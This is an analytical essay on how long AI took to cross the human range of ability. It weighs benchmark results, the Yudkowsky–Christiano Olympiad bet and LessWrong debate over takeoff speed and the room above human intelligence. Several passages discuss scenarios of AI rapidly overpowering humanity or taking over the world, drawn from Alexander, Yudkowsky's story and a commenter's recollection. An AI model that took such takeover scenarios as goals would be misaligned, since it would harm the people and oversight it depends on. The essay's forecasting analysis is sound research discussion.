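The longest figure for the crossing time is seven times the shortest. The same record gives a fast crossing if the count starts with o1 and a slow one if it starts with GPT-3, so people can pick the starting model that suits the conclusion they want.

However, test scores limit this choice. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it reported that the model had scored at about the 89th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance test. Its predecessor GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, had scored at about the 70th. The comparison group was mostly teenagers hoping to go to college, so a typical adult would presumably have scored lower. Language models had therefore entered the human range on school mathematics by the end of 2022 at the latest. Counts that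 start from GPT-4, GPT-4o or o1 begin partway up that range, and their rows leave out much of the lower half.

That leaves a start between GPT-3 in mid-2020 and ChatGPT in November 2022, which makes the crossing four to six and a half years long. The start was arguably later, because GPT-4 could pass an exam and then botch a sum that a shopkeeper would get right. If "village idiot level" means being at least as dependable as a dull adult, it's not clear that GPT-4 qualified. o1 was among the first models to write out long working before answering, which made such blunders rarer. But anyone who requires dependability at the bottom of the range should also require it at the top, and a model that solves one open problem in eleven isn't dependable there.

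Mathematics has no single test or rating scale that covers the whole human range, as chess ratings do from beginners to Magnus Carlsen. GPT-3's 5% comes from school competitions, the Riemann proof comes from research, and the Olympiad falls in between. We know how many years each step took, but not what fraction of the range it covered.

### Competitive programming

Competitive programming comes closer to having a single scale, because the website Codeforces rates everyone who enters its contests with a system like chess's Elo. OpenAI rated GPT-4 at 392 in March 2023, below the 5th percentile of human entrants. GPT-4o reached 808, the 11th percentile. In September 2024, four months after GPT-4o's release, OpenAI rated o1 at 1673, the 89th percentile, and in February 2025 it rated o3 at 2724, the 99.8th.

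Language models took less than two years to go from the bottom 5% to the top 0.2%. StarCraft programs took about twenty years to reach the same percentile. Later in 2025, a Gemini model performed at gold-medal level at the ICPC World Finals, the main programming contest for university teams (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, *Humanity's First Exam*, 2026).

Percentiles understate how wide the top of the range is. The 11th and 89th percentiles on Codeforces are 865 rating points apart, while the top 0.2% spans nearly 1,300 points, up to the best human rating of around 4,000. A model can overtake most competitors in four months and still have most of the rating points left to gain. Codeforces rates only people who took up competitive programming, so these figures describe a crossing of their range and exclude ordinary people who have never programmed.

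### Work that models still can't do to a human standard

After the Riemann proof, Yudkowsky said people had named the hypothesis in advance as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. *Understanding AI* raised the possibility that the skill might not carry over far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, in which case AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Several tests from the same autumn are relevant to this question.

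The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain why they didn't trust ordinary benchmarks for this. Benchmark designers usually want to compare new models with old ones rather than with people, and they prefer tasks that are easy to grade. Developers also sometimes train models for the tests. So the group took 11 tasks from its real work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and graded the results as it would a colleague's. In October the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about 65% of the tasks' requirements on average.

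Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise with newer models in November. None of the six met the standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt. They also had trouble identifying the important findings and preferred their own output to better work by people.

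This is good evidence that AI hadn't reached the top of the human range in this kind of research, but it provides little evidence about the bottom. Epoch hires skilled people, and most adults would also fail its standard on every task, probably by more than 18 points.

*Humanity's First Exam* tests the bottom of the human range directly, with 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture and asks how many coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When they had to be right every time, over repeated tries and close variants of a question, their average fell to 85.8%. Part of that drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time is right four times in a row only 89% of the time. The weakest models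 did far worse, and one was consistently right on only about a fifth of the question families.

About three quarters of the wrong answers were in visual perception, where letting the models reason for longer helped much less than it did with text. But Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models had answered it wrong in May or June 2026, and if a failure would look absurd to an ordinary person. The exam therefore shows that such failures exist, but not how common they are in everyday use. They may not last long, since Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the exam over the previous six months.

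Language models fall below the human range most clearly on physical tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model got five practice runs per task and could keep the notes and code it had written. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* reports that the best of the nine models, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts.

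Every model got full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages, and Astra played a toy piano. But no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models placed five dishes in total. Grasping was the main problem. Whenever a model got a box onto a shelf, the robot had squeezed it between its palms instead of closing its fingers around it.

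Nobody tested people in the same simulation, and the controls may explain some of the failure. Laurente-Ticong reports that in a separate experiment with real robot arms, better control software raised Astra's success at standing up three bottles from 5 attempts in 10 to all 10, with no change to the model. An adult controlling a robot by writing code might also drop dishes. But almost anyone can load a washing machine by hand, and an AI that needs a better interface before it can do so has not yet matched them.

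Language models' performance at games is uneven in the same way. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in about six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of their runs at its basic difficulty. But an earlier issue of *The Epoch Brief*, from July (Epoch AI, 2026), introduced a test based on a complex board game and described the models as struggling to learn from experience.

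### Why village-idiot level has no date

When AI reached the village idiot's level depends on how many ordinary adult skills are counted. If one is enough, AI reached it in the 1940s, when computers already did arithmetic better than anyone. If AI has to match him at every skill, it hasn't reached it yet, because it still can't do laundry as well as he can.

The same problem affects the other end of the range, and mixing the two standards gives a meaningless result. If the crossing starts when a model can do everything the village idiot can and ends at the Riemann hypothesis, the crossing time is negative, because AI did something that no mathematician had managed in 167 years before it could wash dishes. On Yudkowsky's line, a system has to pass the village idiot before it reaches Einstein. But a system that is better than the best people at some tasks and worse than ordinary people at others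 has no single position on that line.

A compromise is to ask when AI matches people at most tasks, but the answer depends on which tasks are counted. Ethan Mollick counts only intellectual work that can be done on a computer, and asks whether AI is as good as most human experts at most of it. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a post in his newsletter One Useful Thing, he concludes that Claude Fable 5.2 is almost there, and that its remaining gaps are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors. He acknowledges that his definition leaves out the physical world, dealings with other people and most actual jobs, and "almost" would be hard to defend if these were included.

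The answer also depends on which AI you ask. A reporter gave several systems the mathematics and English reading questions from South Korea's university entrance exam in November. A paid Claude model got all 74 right. The free version of ChatGPT got every English question right but only 32 of the 46 in mathematics, and left 12 unconfirmed. The Korea Times' *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* (2026) makes clear that this wasn't a controlled ranking. Still, the results show how two people using AI on the same day could form quite different ideas of how far up the human range it had got.

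Timing one task at a time doesn't fully remove the problem either, because a task like "mathematics" combines several skills that can be at different stages. At one Olympiad, AlphaGeometry 2 solved a geometry problem in seconds, but neither it nor DeepMind's other system solved any of the combinatorics problems.

### What the Epoch Capabilities Index measures

Forecasters who want one number for AI's overall capability often use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Epoch AI fits straight lines to the scores of models that set a record when they were released. The record rose by about 6 points a year before reasoning models like o1, and has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

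GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, GPT-4o 129 in May 2024 and GPT-5 150 in August 2025. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, when the line fitted to earlier models predicted 168. The 90% interval was about 164 to 174, so the score was right at the top of it. Some of the excess may come from the scale, because scores change as Epoch adds results. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points, and by November Epoch's score for the same model was 169.

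The index is good evidence of how fast AI has improved, but it can't show how wide the human range is, because nobody has a score for the village idiot or for Einstein. If the range were 28 points wide, AI would have needed nearly five years to cross it at the old pace and two years at the new one, so a short crossing since 2024 needn't mean that the range is narrow. The index also can't measure the distance from a chimpanzee to a person, since a chimpanzee can't take any of the tests.

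It also shows how arbitrary the choice of starting model can be. The record hardly moved in the year after GPT-4 came out, and in February 2024 Claude 3 Opus raised it by 0.3 points. Starting the count from GPT-4 rather than Claude 3 Opus adds almost a year to the crossing time, even though the difference in their ability is too small to measure.

A single score also hides how uneven a model's abilities are. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on the index's mathematics benchmarks and 164 on software engineering, a gap of about five months of progress at 14 points a year. The gaps between benchmarks and other work are larger, and the index includes only benchmarks. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are roughly level on the index but were 17 points apart on Epoch's own office work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using internal data from OpenAI and Google, that forecasts extrapolated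 from index scores badly overestimate the length of research task AI can handle in practice, and that the error has been growing.

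## Why did the crossing take years, and does that refute the comparison?

Language models took at least four years to get from school mathematics to research, while Yudkowsky's picture had led many readers to expect a month or less. In 2025 a user on X wrote that the biggest lesson of recent years was that the chart with the tiny gap between village idiot and Einstein "was completely wrong". Yudkowsky replied that he had "underestimated this distance", at least partly out of youthful idealism.

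He also defended himself by writing that the crossing had taken less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, both from 2024. He added that he had won a bet on the matter.

Seven percent of 75 years is five and a quarter years, roughly the time from GPT-3's release in June 2020 to 2025. But in 2025 AI did not yet match the best mathematicians or physicists, so the crossing was unfinished. If we count to the Riemann proof in November 2026, the crossing took about 8% of the total time starting from GPT-3, or about 3% starting from GPT-4o or o1. Both shares are still small, but they equal shares of the distance only if AI improved at a steady rate. If yearly progress doubled every ten years, the last 7% of the 75 years would contain about 31% of all the progress.

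### What Yudkowsky conceded

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, posted Yudkowsky's reply on the forum LessWrong. Shlegeris wrote that he had long considered the picture the most obvious case of Yudkowsky and his colleagues being "super wrong about how AI would go". He complained that they had never publicly reckoned with the error, even though it had become steadily clearer over eight years.

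Adam Scholl, another reader, asked what evidence he meant. Scholl understood the essay to say that the known differences between people, or between people and animals, are little guide to how large such differences could be in principle. The pace of chatbot progress has no bearing on that claim. Shlegeris agreed and called his own reading sloppy. He had thought Yudkowsky was admitting a mistake about how much time, effort or money it would take to get from one level to the next, and he wondered whether Yudkowsky had misread himself in the same way.

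Yudkowsky then wrote that Shlegeris had understood him correctly and had nothing to take back. He said his own mistake was about how long AI would take to get from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein", and that he hadn't thought either of them was talking about the room above Einstein. He was therefore giving up his version of the claim that AI would cross that range quickly, but keeping the claim about the room above it. He did not say whether he had changed his mind about brain design.

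How much he gave up depends on what counts as fast. One commenter pointed out that the best language models could barely reason until December 2024 and that two had won Olympiad gold eight months later. The commenter thought AI might reach Einstein's level within a couple of years, in which case the picture would have aged very well. In mathematics this forecast came true in 23 months. Another commenter would have called the curve close to vertical even if the crossing took ten more years and included another AI winter, a period when funding and progress slow sharply.

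A commenter who had worked at Yudkowsky's institute remembered a much stronger claim, that within days, weeks or months AI would go from being almost useless for intellectual work to being able to overpower humanity. The commenter said many of the institute's forecasts made sense only if this was true. The claim is consistent with the "weeks or hours" of the 2008 debate with Hanson. A crossing of several years does refute that stronger claim for the kind of AI that people have built.

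Scholl doubted that the old takeoff forecasts had been tested yet, because they were mostly about what would happen once AI was far more advanced than anything in 2025, and world output had shown no sign of doubling. Someone else thought takeoff had begun under conditions nobody had modelled, because programs short of AGI were already speeding up programming and mathematics. The reply was that Christiano had expected powerful AI to transform the world visibly before incredibly powerful AI arrived, so a takeoff that started in the barely changed world of 2025 would be fast in his sense.

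### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky didn't say which bet he had won, but it was almost certainly one with Christiano about the International Mathematical Olympiad. That bet was public and with a peer, and Yudkowsky had won it that summer. The two men had also looked for other disagreements they could settle and found none, which fits Yudkowsky's remark that clear bets were rare.

In November 2021, Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at an International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano set out the terms of their bet in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* and, after emailing Yudkowsky, treated Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16%. Christiano gave only a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem of a contest, usually problem 6.

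Both men therefore thought gold was unlikely, but Yudkowsky had given it twice the probability that Christiano had. By the standard rule for weighing evidence, someone who had trusted them equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. If no AI had won gold, that person should have trusted Christiano more, but only by 0.92 to 0.84, or about 1.1 to 1. A reader objected that neither man had put much effort into the question and suggested a factor of 1.05 instead of 2. Christiano largely agreed and moved his calculation to a footnote.

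The deadline caused some confusion because Yudkowsky and Christiano had mentioned both the end of 2025 and the contest itself. In a comment on the forecasting market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano asked that the bet count only an AI built before the Olympiad. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* reports that OpenAI's model kept to the students' time limit, used no tools or internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Google's and OpenAI's models each scored 35 out of 42, the minimum for gold, according to *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*. The market resolved in Yudkowsky's favour, and Christiano confirmed the result.

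This is weak support for a small gap between village idiot and Einstein. The bet set a date for reaching the level of the best teenagers but none for leaving the bottom of the range, so it couldn't measure how long the crossing took. Christiano had written in advance that it didn't "bear that much on deep facts about intelligence". But he also said that a gold would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that engineering effort matters more than slow, smooth scaling.

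Luck also played a part. Christiano had noted that in some years the problems suit machines, and that an AI with four attempts would probably get one such year. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while problem 6 was much harder than any problem AI had solved. Neither model solved it, so Christiano's more confident prediction was correct.

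His guesses about lesser medals are more relevant to the crossing. He gave bronze or silver about a 20% chance, so he thought AI might well reach medal standard but stay below gold for some time. DeepMind's systems reached silver standard in July 2024, and Gemini reached gold a year later.

A commenter who reread part of the 2021 debate judged that Christiano had done slightly better overall. Christiano had expected more investment and revenue before AGI, and a smoother rise in coding ability. Comparing the two men's forecasts was difficult because Yudkowsky had mostly avoided confident predictions.

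### Is the human range simply wide?

Participants in the discussion gave several explanations for why the crossing took years. Few included forecasts for 2026, but each implies something about what should have happened next.

The simplest explanation is that people differ greatly in ability. One commenter accepted the argument from similar brains in 2022 but later thought, as Grace does, that the similarity is almost no evidence of a narrow range. AI Impacts had suggested that the range from mediocre to genius is many times larger than the range below mediocre, but warned that learned skills might account for much of the difference.

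If the range of human ability is wide, AI should take a long time to go from ordinary to the best in each field. In programming, however, language models climbed from the bottom 5% of Codeforces entrants to the top 0.2% in under two years. A wide range would explain why the crossing took longer than a month. But chess programs took 49 years to cross a wide range, so width alone can't explain why mathematics took only four to six and a half years.

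Another reader defended the comparison by applying it to AI models. The best models of 2025 and the second-rank ones had much the same architecture and training, apart from various tweaks. In this version, GPT-5 was Einstein, Meta's weaker Llama 4 was the village idiot, and a tiny model that runs on a laptop was the chimpanzee. This is a fair point about design, but the crossing can still be slow because engineers have to find the tweaks.

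### Learning from human text

Thane Ruthenis, who had published the sceptical post *A Bear Case* in March 2025, doubted that the slow crossing revealed a large gap between dull and clever people. He attributed the slowness to how developers build language models. They first train a model to predict human-written text, which takes it from random output to roughly human level in months. But developers have far more ordinary human thinking for the model to imitate, from the internet, than brilliant thinking.

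Further gains therefore need better data or reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever behavior earned reward. Ruthenis thought reinforcement learning used computing power less efficiently and gave less general results, so progress was fast at first and then much slower. The old forecasts of explosive growth had assumed a single training process that runs from random output past human level to superintelligence. AlphaZero's training, in which it taught itself chess in four hours, is a small example of such a process.

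Ryan Greenblatt, Shlegeris's colleague at Redwood Research, replied that there had been no slowdown. The length of task that AI could complete, measured by how long the task takes a person, had grown smoothly up to GPT-4 and if anything slightly faster since. When developers use computing power well, he argued, performance rises in a roughly straight line with its logarithm:

score = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(computing power)

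Each tenfold increase in computing power adds the same *b* points. Ruthenis answered that he was comparing the speed within one training run with that from one model to the next. A third commenter thought the two agreed about the growth rate but were looking at different spans of time.

The formula supports the third commenter. Suppose that a training run lasts 100 days on the same machines and that *b* is 5. The model gains 5 points between day 1 and day 10, and another 5 between day 10 and day 100. Gaining the next 5 would take 900 more days on those machines, or a 100-day run on ten times as many. Progress would be fast at first and then slow, even with an unlimited supply of brilliant text.

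The formula also suggests why the crossing was faster in mathematics than in chess. Suppose that crossing the human range takes a thousandfold increase in computing power. If computing power doubles every two years, as it roughly did for chess programs, the crossing takes 20 years. If developers increase computing power fivefold every year, the crossing takes 4.3 years. Better methods shorten this further. Within a few years of GPT-4's release, developers could train an equally good model with much less computing power.

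Ruthenis's account implied that gains in 2026 would be slow and laborious, while Greenblatt's implied that they would continue at about the same rate as before. Greenblatt's was much closer to the test results. The Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising more than twice as fast as it had before reasoning models, and in mathematics, AI systems went from Olympiad gold to the Riemann proof in 16 months.

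Specialists had not expected this. Willison (2025) quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who wrote just after the Olympiad that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon. Litt pointed out that contestants spend an average of an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. He listed unclear rewards and a lack of training data among the likely obstacles, much as Ruthenis did, but said developers might solve some or all of the obstacles soon.

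OpenAI's announcement had compared tests by how long the best people take to solve a problem: about 0.1 minutes for GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic, 1 minute for MATH, 10 for the American Invitational exam and 100 for the Olympiad. Three more tenfold steps lead to 100,000 minutes, or about ten months of full-time work, the scale of a research project. Language models had taken ten months to go the two steps from 90% on MATH to Olympiad gold. At that pace, the three steps to research projects would take another 15 months, until October 2026. OpenAI posted its 722 manuscripts that month. The close match is partly luck, because the human times are rough and someone could reasonably date the steps differently.

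The evidence outside mathematics and code is more mixed. In November, no model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on any of its tasks, which is what we would expect if good examples were scarce. But the leading model's average had risen quickly, from about 65% to 82% in a month.

Steady progress can also feel uneven because, as another LessWrong commenter explained, tasks differ by many orders of magnitude in the "conceptual resolution" they need, which is roughly the level of detail a system has to get right. Once models can do most everyday tasks, most people barely notice when that resolution doubles. The commenter's own work was close to the limit of what models could do, so the improvement felt very rapid. The commenter placed professional mathematics beyond that limit, which may be why 2026 came as such a shock to mathematicians.

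### Knowledge in place of intelligence

One commenter, who was unsure, thought that the picture might be right about intelligence and that models were getting their results by other means. Mental performance depends on knowledge as well as intelligence, and vast knowledge can make up for modest intelligence. Language models know far more than any person, including many methods for solving problems. This knowledge hides how badly they learn, since people need far fewer examples to pick up a new concept.

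An invented formula shows how this could slow the crossing. Suppose performance is intelligence multiplied by the base-10 logarithm of the number of facts known. A person with an intelligence of 3 and 10,000 facts scores 12, and so does a model with an intelligence of 1 and a trillion facts. To score 13, the person has to be 8% more intelligent, but the model needs ten times as many facts. Small differences between brains could therefore separate the village idiot from Einstein even though AI takes years to cross the same range.

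Critics of this idea doubted that intelligence is separate from knowledge. One pointed out that children outdo chimpanzees mainly at imitation and social learning, that people find it hard to apply a skill in a distant field, and that some Nobel laureates hold foolish opinions outside their own fields. Someone replied that a person still improves much more than a program does over 1,000 games of chess or Go.

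The reply was that few researchers had tried to make programs learn from so few games, because a program can easily get more by playing itself. Game programs are also very small, and larger networks learn more from the same data. By the rough figures in the discussion, a game program is about a hundredth the size of a language model, which is a tenth to a hundredth the size of a human brain.

If models' abilities came mostly from knowledge, models in 2026 should have been strong where people had already written down the right methods and weak where a problem needed a new one. The autumn's proofs count against this, because experts who knew the published methods had failed on the same problems for decades. A defender could say that combining known methods solves more problems than anyone realized, but that would be hard to tell apart from intelligence. The claim about slow learning has better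 support, since in July Epoch AI was still describing models as struggling to learn from experience in its board-game test.

### Having ideas and judging them

A February 2025 LessWrong post, which argued against timelines of less than ten years, instead distinguished generating thoughts from assessing them. It said language models were better at generating them.

Being able to check answers can make a very large difference. Suppose that one in 100 of a model's attempts at a problem is correct. If a reliable checker examines 300 attempts, it has about a 95% chance of finding a correct one. If the model has to choose among them and can't tell good from bad, it is right 1% of the time. AI should therefore progress quickly wherever something outside the model can check its answers, and slowly elsewhere.

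This explanation best fits the evidence from 2026. Software can check a formal proof line by line, and programmers can run code to see whether it works. Epoch AI's office tasks had no such check, and the models fell short on them and overrated their own work.

A strong version of the explanation goes too far, though. A model that couldn't judge any of the steps in a long proof would rarely finish it. OpenAI's model solved open problems from a single prompt each, so it must have been fairly good at judging its own mathematics. The ten years in the post don't end until 2035, but AI was solving research problems in mathematics much sooner than a reader of the post would have guessed.

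### Are these the minds in the picture?

Ruthenis also defended the picture by arguing that if language models lack something general intelligence requires, their progress is weak evidence of how fast a system that had it would go from dull to brilliant. He still expected the original chart to prove roughly right once somebody builds real AGI.

Another commenter challenged Yudkowsky on the words "apparently a village idiot". The commenter argued that better test scores don't show that a program has anything like the ability that let humans change the world, and saw no reason to place the program at the village idiot's level without evidence of that ability.

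Scott Alexander illustrated a hard takeoff with an AI that is as smart as a cow on January 1 and by February 1 has proved the Riemann hypothesis and started building a ring around the sun. In reality, AI helped prove the hypothesis in November 2026, when language models controlling a simulated robot could barely load a dishwasher. The machines that took years to cross the human range in mathematics were very different from the one in Alexander's example.

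But this explanation would have fit almost any result. If progress had stopped in 2026, its supporters could have said that language models were never the right kind of mind, and they can say the same now that the models have proved famous theorems. To make it a forecast, someone has to say in advance what the models lack and how we would recognize a system that has it.

In 2025 one commenter asked whether AI, working without help, could fully replace even the worst professionals. The commenter's instinct was that in many professions it couldn't, even where it did most of the individual tasks better, but that it was probably already better than the least capable therapists and tutors. If AI hasn't reached the level of the worst professionals in a field, it hasn't begun to cross the range of ability there. By November 2026 the crossing had at least begun in some office work, since two Claude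 models could analyse a data centre as well as a contractor Epoch AI might hire.

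## How much room is there above the best humans?

Yudkowsky gave up his forecast of a quick crossing of the human range, but he kept the claim that minds far more capable than any human are possible. The variety of possible minds, which defenders of this claim often point to, doesn't show how capable a mind can be. An octopus has a mind very unlike ours, for example, but nobody cites it as evidence that a mind could be more capable than Einstein's.

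### Many kinds of mind

The phrase "the space of possible minds" comes from Aaron Sloman, a British philosopher and computer scientist. In *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*, Sloman (1984) argued that researchers should compare many mental skills, and the designs behind them, in people, animals and machines, rather than look for a single line between things that have minds and things that don't. "Clearly there is not just one sort of mind," he wrote (quoted in Ball, 2022). In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) includes extraterrestrials in the space, as well as creatures that could have evolved but never did.

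In later work, Sloman added a second space, of "niches", which are sets of requirements that a design might have to meet. He didn't expect any one design to suit every niche, and thought that comparing two designs would usually mean weighing trade-offs in several dimensions rather than ranking them on a single scale.

In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General*, Yudkowsky considered only minds that could be specified in a trillion bits or fewer. By his count, a claim that all of these minds do something has two to the trillionth power chances to be false, and a claim that at least one of them does it has as many chances to be true. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* makes the same argument with a billion yes-or-no design choices, which give 2^1,000,000,000 designs, a number about 300 million digits long.

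Yudkowsky meant this as a warning against predicting what all AIs will do, and it works well as one, but it doesn't show that there is much room above the best humans. Suppose someone gives a mind an extra billion bits of memory, full of random digits that it never uses. There are 2^1,000,000,000 ways to fill the memory, so there are that many different minds, all equally clever. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, treats minds as software and concludes that there are infinitely many, but unused memory of unlimited size would also give infinitely many equally clever minds. Having many "chances to be true" also doesn't guarantee that any design succeeds, because if a feat is impossible, every design fails at it.

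### Faster, more numerous or better

An argument for height has to explain what would make a mind more capable. Bostrom described three forms of superintelligence, which the reading group summary *Superintelligence 5* sets out:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but faster.
- A collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller minds that work together.
- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, much as people can do things that other animals can't.

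Bostrom compared the speed of neurons and processors. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary processor runs at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times as fast. A mind that much faster than a person's would do a year of human thinking in about three seconds.

But fast parts aren't enough to make a fast mind, because the brain makes up for its slow parts by using a huge number of them at once. Wolfram, in *What If We Had Bigger Brains*, puts the number of connections in a human brain at about 10^14. If each carried 200 signals a second, the brain would handle 2 × 10^16 signals a second. A processor that did one operation per cycle would manage 2 × 10^9 operations a second, so it would take ten million of them to match the brain. The true number is lower, because real neurons seldom fire at their top rate and real chips do many operations per cycle.

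Fast thinking doesn't speed up experiments either, so a project that involves a year of waiting for results still takes at least a year.

Adding minds has its own limits. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. One person running at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching would find it only a bit sooner than one.

Readers of the summary disagreed about how much extra minds contribute to science. One counted significant advances on four lists and reported that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. This reader guessed that the number of scientists had grown by about as much, leaving total output almost unchanged, and blamed poor organization, saying that scientists can't keep up with most of what their colleagues produce. Another reader, who had worked on graphene, a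 sheet of carbon one atom thick, thought the easy discoveries had run out. Many people could have done the first graphene experiments, but each of the reader's own had to be much harder than the last. This reader also doubted that science would keep its present pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s.

The two explanations have different implications for AI. Bostrom expected digital minds to copy themselves and share memories. That might solve a problem of organization, but it wouldn't create new easy discoveries to replace those already made.

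### Skulls and power stations

Unlike a human brain, a machine doesn't have to fit inside a skull or run on about 20 watts. It could be far larger than a brain without being much slower. At 75 metres per second, the top speed given earlier for nerve fibres, a signal takes two milliseconds to cross a 15-centimetre brain. Light travels 600 kilometres in that time.

Energy is a more serious objection. If brains already use energy about as efficiently as physics allows, no machine can do much more thinking per watt. In the discussion of *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, a reader replied that a superintelligence could build itself a brain the size of a factory. The reader thought 10 to 30 powers of ten of improvement were easily available without better efficiency, and gave the output of a single power plant as an example.

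A large power plant produces about a billion watts, enough to run 50 million human brains. That is just under eight powers of ten more than one brain uses, and reaching 25 would take the entire output of the sun. Still, a machine with the energy of 50 million brains would have plenty of room to surpass Einstein if it used that energy well.

### Einstein and the falling apple

Yudkowsky's main argument about quality is that people waste most of their evidence. He made it in a story, *That Alien Message*, set in a world where the average IQ is 140 and potential Einsteins are one in a thousand. The stars begin to flicker once a second, and each flicker carries one bit. After a month and a half and 4,194,304 bits, they stop for ten years. Scientists work out from this one batch that the bits may show objects in a five-dimensional space, and later batches confirm it. The senders are slow, rather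 dim beings who are simulating humanity's universe on their computer. Humanity learns their psychology, gets onto their internet and has nanotechnology in their world within three of their days, which is half a billion years for humanity.

Yudkowsky concluded that Einstein fell far short of using his observations efficiently. He wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. He accepted that there is a limit to how much can be learned from evidence, since one more bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. But he thought people wrongly assume that any limit must be close to what they are used to.

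He is right about that mistake, but his story mostly illustrates the advantages of speed and numbers. Its people succeed because they have thousands of Einsteins and think about 60 billion times faster than the senders, which is 6,000 times the ratio between Bostrom's processors and neurons. In *My Childhood Role Model*, Yudkowsky explained that he wrote about a civilization because readers wouldn't imagine a lone machine being creative. He also pointed out that if an important insight takes five minutes, a person awake for 16 hours a day has time for 5,760 of them a month. Nobody gets close to this, so human scientists may leave a lot of room for improvement.

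The apple example depends on the difference between thinking of a theory and having evidence for it. Newton's and Einstein's predictions for a one-metre fall differ by about a billionth of a metre, which no webcam could detect. Yudkowsky's wording allows for this, since he said only that relativity would be under consideration. No computer could run his ideal reasoner, just as none could run AIXI. Einstein was certainly far below that ideal, as is any mind that anyone could build.

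### A hundred standard deviations

In *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014), the physicist Stephen Hsu estimated how much room there is within our own species. He assumed that about 10,000 genetic variants affect intelligence and that their small effects add up. The number of favourable variants a person carries would then vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about √10,000, or 100. John von Neumann, at perhaps six standard deviations above average, would have had about 600 more than the average person. Hsu calculated that someone with nearly all 10,000 would be about 100 standard deviations above average.

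To keep the calculation simple, Hsu left out how common each variant is. Elsewhere in the paper, he used an example in which the harmful version of each variant has a frequency of 10%. The average person then carries 1,000 harmful versions, and one standard deviation is about √1,000, or 32. Removing all 1,000 would raise the average person by about 32 standard deviations, less than a third of the headline figure.

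The figure of 10,000 variants is weakly supported. Hsu got it from data on several thousand people. He found about 40 genetic differences for each standard deviation of ability, but estimated that noise alone could produce 50 to 100. By 2026, the largest search had found 620 places in the genome linked to intelligence.

A bigger problem is whether the effects would keep adding up. Hsu thought they look additive today partly because the harmful versions are rare, so that few people carry any particular pair that might interact. He accepted that the underlying biology could be far from additive. Someone with every favourable version would have a combination that nobody has ever had, and a curve can look straight over the range where people exist and bend beyond it. Suppose that the true gain, in standard deviations, is

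gain = 30 × (1 − e^(−*x*/30))

where *x* is the gain that simple addition predicts. At *x* = 6 the true gain is 5.4, and there are too few people like von Neumann for anyone to notice the difference. At *x* = 100 it is only 29.

Hsu defended the extrapolation with examples from farming. After more than 100 generations of selection, strains of maize bred for high and low oil content differ by about 32 times the original standard deviation. Wild hens lay about one egg a month, while farm hens lay almost one a day. Breeding can go far beyond the natural range. But the maize figure is the distance between strains bred in opposite directions, so the gain in either direction is smaller. A trait can also reach a limit. A hen takes about a day to form an egg, so breeders can't get ten eggs a day by collecting more good genetic variants.

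Hsu also made a more modest claim, that some combination of existing variants would put a person as far beyond von Neumann as von Neumann was beyond a normal human, or 12 standard deviations above average. In Hsu's example, that would require removing about 380 of the average person's 1,000 harmful variants, which is a much shorter extrapolation. The claim is plausible, but standard deviations measure how unusual a person is, so nobody can say what someone at that level could do.

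### Are people already universal?

The physicist David Deutsch argues that there is no higher kind of mind than the human one. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can in principle understand anything that any mind can explain. He accepts that another mind might think faster or remember more, but argues that people can make up the difference with computers.

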